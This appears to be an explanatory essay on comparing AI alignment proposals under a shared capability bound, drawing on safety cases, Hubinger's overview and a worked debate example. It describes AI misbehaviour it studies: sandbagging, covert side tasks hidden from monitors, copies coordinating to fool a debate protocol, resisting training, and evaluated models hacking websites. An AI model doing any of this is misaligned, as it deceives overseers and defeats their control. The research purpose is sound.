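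Training against an answer key helps reveal hidden ability, but only on tasks with known answers, and an AI that deliberately held back might still go undetected. Tests can also overstate ability. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes how an agent can earn a high score through a shortcut that the test exposes, without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. Two models with equal scores on such a test may not be equally capable.

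### Many methods on the same models

Anthropic's August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), held far more factors constant. In it, AI agents invented training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. These methods change a model rather than oversee one, but the design would also suit comparisons of oversight schemes.

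For each kind of misbehaviour, every method started from the same small model and could train it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Methods could not copy behaviour from a stronger model. A separate program scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score it closed. If the untrained model scored 40% and the trained one 70%, the method had closed half the gap. The program combined several benchmarks, and a method got no credit unless it improved every one. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, since a model can become safer by becoming less capable. A further benchmark, which the agents never saw, tested whether the improvement carried over.

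The best AI-designed methods beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark for all ten failures. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best AI-designed method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The AI agents and the human researchers started with identical models but had different numbers of attempts. The agents could see their scores and try again, and their result for each failure was the best of roughly 150 methods. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas, and there were only about four for each failure. If every method were equally good and each measurement were typically off by 5 points, the best of 150 would appear about 13 points better than it really was, and the best of four about 5 points better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge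 this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison between people and AI.

The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For those models, the study compares the selected method only with no treatment, so it doesn't show whether the ranking of methods would hold for a more capable AI.

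## What would one capability bound for all alignment proposals look like?

Experiments can compare proposals only on AIs that already exist. To compare proposals for more capable AIs, researchers have to describe what those AIs could do and evaluate every proposal against that same description.

Evan Hubinger took a step towards this in the year he ranked proposals by complexity class. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asked the same four questions about each proposal:

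- Outer alignment: would people like a model that really pursued the training objective?
- Inner alignment: would the training actually produce a model that pursues it?
- Training competitiveness: could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford the training without losing that lead?
- Performance competitiveness: could the finished AI do the work that people want advanced AI to do?

Most earlier papers looked at one approach at a time and focused on outer alignment. Asking all four questions about eleven proposals made them much easier to compare, but the imagined AI still differed from one proposal to another.

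For example, the STEM AI proposal would train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics. Hubinger expected this model to be less able to trick people because it wouldn't have learned how they think. He wasn't sure the restriction would work, because a model that reasons only about science might still build other models that reason about people. He gave debate credit for what arbitrarily strong debaters could prove to a judge, though he pointed out that no real model is arbitrarily strong.

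Hubinger assumed infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time when assessing two proposals, and these assumptions helped one and hurt the other. In imitative amplification, a model learns to imitate the person it assists. Under these assumptions, it would behave like an endless tree of people consulting each other, which he hoped people could make safe. In microscope AI, people study a predictive model to learn what it has discovered, and never let it act. He thought a perfect predictor might contain a deceptive process, so the proposal was probably not outer aligned. He added that this argument relies on a limit no computer could reach, and that realistic approximations could be completely fine.

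The defenders' resources varied too. Many of the proposals rely on transparency (interpretability) tools. Hubinger doubted that they would catch a deceptive model that was actively trying to trick them. Microscope AI needs tools good enough to show that a model isn't optimising for anything. Hubinger acknowledged that the outcome depends on the tools, but anyone ranking the proposals has to guess how good the tools will be.

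### What developers assume their models can't do

AI developers have since made more specific assumptions about particular models. Some appear in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes between arguing that a system can't cause serious harm, however anyone modifies or uses it, and arguing that it could but controls prevent it. This is close to the distinction between capability and access. However, the paper treats training a model to refuse harmful requests as an inherent limit. A model may still be able to do what it refuses to do, so a capability bound shouldn't count refusals as limits.

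In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a misaligned AI could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of its own circumstances) and the stealth of the most skilled humans. It then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining this argument and published their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised its clarity but doubted that severe harm requires so much stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460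 million. In both cases, code with privileged access did the damage without any concealment when ordinary checks failed. The reviewers defined severe harm as at least $1 billion in losses, so only the CrowdStrike example qualifies, but one example is enough to cast doubt on the stealth threshold.

The reviewers also asked how long the argument would remain valid. Situational awareness and some of the skills behind deception make an AI more useful, so developers are working to increase them. The reviewers recommended that a safety case explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a reworked argument for a Gemini 2.5 coding agent. It still relies partly on inability, but notes that any future version would probably drop that part.

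Anthropic's assumptions about its own models changed even faster. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) stated the conditions under which its conclusions would also apply to later models. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and first asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that the argument seemed to depend on.

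In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still cited Claude Opus 4.6's limited ability to carry out long software tasks. Two months later, the company no longer relied on general limits of that kind. In Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), it judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, might be able to perform every task in its threat scenarios if nobody monitored the model and it could fail and try again. The company relied only on limits to the model's reliability and its ability to act covertly, and it tested three abilities in particular:

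- Opaque reasoning means working through a complex task without writing the reasoning down. Mythos Preview did much better at mathematics when it could write out its reasoning. Replacing that reasoning with a paraphrase didn't hurt its results, so it apparently wasn't hiding useful information in the wording.
- Secret keeping means carrying out a task without mentioning it. In one set of tests, the model had to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When it wrote long chains of thought, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, up from roughly zero for earlier models.
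- Careful and decisive action means recognising a good opportunity and leaving the others alone. One prompt made the model so cautious that it attempted only one of these side tasks, where it succeeded about 35% of the time. The same prompt made it less successful on a second set of tests.

Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't reliably perform complex covert tasks, but called its evidence only "moderately strong". The tests put the secret in the model's instructions, and such a secret may be harder to keep than a goal the model already had. Anthropic also hadn't trained the model specifically for these tests, so it couldn't rule out that the model had done badly on purpose.

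These documents come close to a capability bound, because they state what an AI can't do, give measurements and include a date. But each was written to decide whether one company's model was safe under that company's own safeguards. To compare proposals, researchers would need to apply the same limits to each one.

### A template

The template below is an illustration, not an established standard. Each of its five entries is a capability of the adversary that could determine whether some proposal works.

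| Entry | What the level states | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Computation relative to the overseer | how much more computation the AI uses than the trusted models that help its overseers | records of hardware and training |
| Mismatch between the AI's concepts and human ones | how long an honest translation into human terms may be, compared with a model of human judgement | studies of smaller models that researchers understand well |
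| Knowledge of the scheme | which details the AI doesn't know, such as random choices its overseers haven't made yet | secrecy measures, and tests that ask the AI to guess |
| Coordination between copies | whether copies can secretly help each other, even when this costs one of them reward | tests in which one copy monitors another |
| Influence over its own training | whether the AI can recognise training and act to control what it learns | tests on models that researchers have deliberately misaligned |

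Each entry needs a level, a reason or measurement, and a date. If the evidence is weak, a higher level is safer. For example, Anthropic used Claude models to grade and monitor Mythos Preview, so those models might have had a chance to cover for it. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts and saw no sign of this. They also tested scenarios in which a model might have an incentive to overlook another copy's bad behaviour, but these were few and probably not very realistic. This evidence is too weak to rule out coordination in a more capable AI.

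A model's knowledge of the scheme can change even if its intelligence doesn't. When asked to guess the main gaps in Anthropic's monitoring, Mythos Preview didn't name them. Anthropic left these gaps out of the public version of its report, partly so that later models wouldn't learn about them from their training data. If the gaps leaked, a bound based on the AI not knowing them could quickly become out of date. Following Kerckhoffs, a cautious bound would assume that the AI knows everything about the scheme except a few specified secrets.

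The mismatch in concepts is probably the hardest entry to measure. ARC's contest rules set no limit on it, but even a rough limit would be more useful for comparing proposals. Researchers would have to estimate it carefully, because a test of questions people can answer may miss the concepts people lack. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns against this kind of circularity, where a test of whether an AI lacks an ability already assumes the AI lacks it. Its checklist for developers also includes making sure that the assumptions in separate safety cases are compatible, and anyone comparing two proposals should do the same.

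Nobody knows what future AIs will be able to do, but a capability bound doesn't require a prediction, because it supports conditional conclusions such as "if an AI stays within these limits, scheme A works and scheme B doesn't". Developers still have to judge whether their AI is within the limits, and even current models are becoming harder to measure. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. If developers change their minds about whether their AI is within the limits, they don't have to redo the comparison.

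Researchers would record access separately for each scheme, including how many AIs it uses, what they can read and whom they can contact. They would also need to check the record's accuracy. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic for failing to notice that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation. Some of the models had hacked real websites, and the company found out only in a later review.

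Finally, every proposal would get the same budget for computation, human judgements and research tools.

### Three proposals under three bounds

Suppose that the owners of the SmartVault want an AI to tell them whether the diamond is still there. They are considering three proposals:

- Plain training: they train a reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence.
- Complexity penalty: they do the same, but also penalise reporters that take a long description.
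- Prover-estimator debate: a prover splits its case into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability.

The first two use a single reporter that reads the predictor's internal state. Debate uses two AIs that exchange messages. All three have the same budget, which is large enough for the estimator's extra computation.

The three capability bounds differ in two entries:

| | Low bound | Middle bound | High bound |
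|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | no more than the overseers' trusted models | up to 1,000 times as much | up to a million times as much |
| Concepts | the same as people's | different, but an honest translation is shorter than a model of human judgement | so different that an honest translation may be longer |

Under every bound, the AI knows everything about the scheme except random choices its overseers haven't made yet. It can't coordinate with copies of itself or influence its own training. These levels are invented, so no measurements support them.

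The example needs a few more assumptions. Under the low bound, the AI can't do anything that would fool its overseers. The training answers contain no mistakes. A reporter becomes either an honest direct translator or a human simulator, and training may produce either one if both score equally well. In debate, training finds strategies as good as the theorem requires. The question about the diamond has a stable argument that people could check in pieces, perhaps because many independent sensors recorded what happened.

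With these assumptions, what researchers had proved or argued by December 2026 gives the following results:

| | Low bound | Middle bound | High bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | Holds. Even a human simulator is right, because people are never fooled. | Fails. A human simulator scores just as well and repeats people's mistakes. | Fails, for the same reason. |
| Complexity penalty | Holds. Either reporter gives the right answer. | Holds. The direct translator is simpler, so the penalty favours it. | Fails. The human simulator may be simpler. |
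| Prover-estimator debate | Holds. People can check the answer directly. | Holds, on average over many questions. The prover can put each step in human terms. | Not known. The prover may know the answer without being able to support it in terms people can judge. |

The complexity penalty works under every bound where plain training works, and also under the middle bound. Debate does at least as well as the complexity penalty under every bound, however the unknown case turns out. Debate therefore ranks first, possibly tied with the complexity penalty, and plain training ranks last, whichever bound is realistic.

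But a worst-case ranking leaves out how likely each failure is. Under the high bound, plain training might still produce a direct translator by luck. If the human simulator is simpler, the complexity penalty makes that luck less likely. A developer who expected an AI that capable and had to choose between these two proposals might therefore prefer plain training, even though it never ranks higher in the table.

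The unknown case may also be less dangerous than the failures beside it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' soundness result shows that a good enough estimator keeps such a prover's average payoff low, so developers could see from the payoff that training hadn't worked. They would get no such warning with a human simulator, because it gets every training question right.

Each result needs a date as well as a bound, because proofs can be corrected later. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem originally contained an error in its definition of a stable argument, which involved the probability of one subclaim given others. The corrected version, dated July 2026, limits changes in the probability of each subclaim on its own. Anyone who had listed debate as holding because of the original theorem would have had to recheck the entry.

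### Adding a new power

Now suppose a breaker finds evidence that copies of an AI can secretly coordinate, and that they keep doing so even when it lowers one copy's reward. Under the middle bound, the prover can give a false answer and the estimator can rate it as likely true. The prover then selects only true subclaims for closer examination, so the people at the end of the debate check one true statement and never discover that the answer was false.

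Debate now fails under the middle bound, but the complexity penalty still holds because a single reporter has no partner to coordinate with, so the ranking of the two has reversed. Under the low bound, coordination makes no difference because people can check the answer themselves. Under the high bound, the result for debate changes from unknown to failure, so the complexity penalty now does at least as well as debate under every bound.

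A shared bound would require researchers to retest every proposal whenever they add a power to the list. In its contest, the Alignment Research Center applied its growing list of counterexamples only to new proposals. Researchers should also retest proposals that have already failed, since these might pass if the bound is corrected.

Someone may worry that a fixed list will stop breakers from thinking of anything else. Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of Anthropic's August 2026 report, which analyses eight ways a misaligned AI could cause catastrophic harm. He argues that if a company designs its defences with eight dangers in mind, success against those eight is poor evidence of how well the defences would work against a ninth. Success would be better evidence if the company hadn't considered the eight dangers when designing the defences.

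A capability bound is less restrictive than a list of dangers, because it limits what the AI can do but leaves its plans open. The breaker may combine the permitted powers in any way, just as an attacker in a cryptographic game may use any method that fits the time limit. Still, the five entries could easily miss something important, such as an unusual ability to persuade people. One remedy, from the checklist in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, is to include at least one threat that nobody discusses in the literature. Researchers could also ask a separate team to think of adversaries within the bound and keep them secret until the designers have finished. Breakers could also be allowed to report counterexamples that exceed the bound, as long as these are labelled as such and not counted against only one proposal.

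### When every proposal fails

Suppose the next power on the list is a general ability to resist training. Under the middle bound, an AI with this ability could remain a human simulator despite the complexity penalty. All three proposals would then fail under both the middle and high bounds, and the comparison would end in a tie.

An unlimited adversary could have the same effect as (1000, 1) had on the invented schemes P, Q and R. Developers would then have to compare the proposals under lower bounds. In this example, they could ask how much resistance to training each proposal can tolerate. For instance, a weak tendency to preserve old habits might not overcome the complexity penalty.

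Researchers should choose the capability levels before they know the results, and preferably choose more than three. Otherwise a designer could place the middle level just below the point where a favoured scheme fails. The levels should also vary computation, coordination and influence over training separately. If all three increased together, researchers couldn't tell which one had broken a scheme.

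Another objection is that proposals may be meant for different stages of AI development. The designer of a simple safeguard for next year's models may never have claimed that it would work on an AI a million times larger, so failing it under the high bound may seem unfair. Developers could still use a safeguard that fails there. For example, they could use the complexity penalty for AIs within the middle bound and replace it later. To compare such plans fairly, they would have to test all the proposals for a given stage at that stage, rather than test one on next year's AI and its rival on an AI from ten years later.

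A staged plan also needs a way to tell when an AI has become too capable for the current safeguard. This is difficult if the safeguard fails silently, as with the human simulator. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case wanted developers to say in advance what would invalidate their argument, and a staged plan could do the same for each bound. For the complexity penalty, developers might stop relying on it once honest translations in well-understood test models became nearly as long as models of human judgement. They would need to leave a margin below that limit, because an AI may improve between tests. Anthropic expects to redo its analysis for any new training run that could plausibly change its conclusions, since even a similar model may behave differently.

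Some proposals are also meant for different jobs. Hubinger pointed out that STEM AI, unlike the other approaches in his overview, couldn't help with alignment research, because its safety depends on the AI never modeling people. STEM AI might withstand more adversaries than debate and still be useless to a developer who wants help supervising the next AI. A capability bound doesn't account for this difference, so a comparison also has to state what work each proposal would let the AI do.
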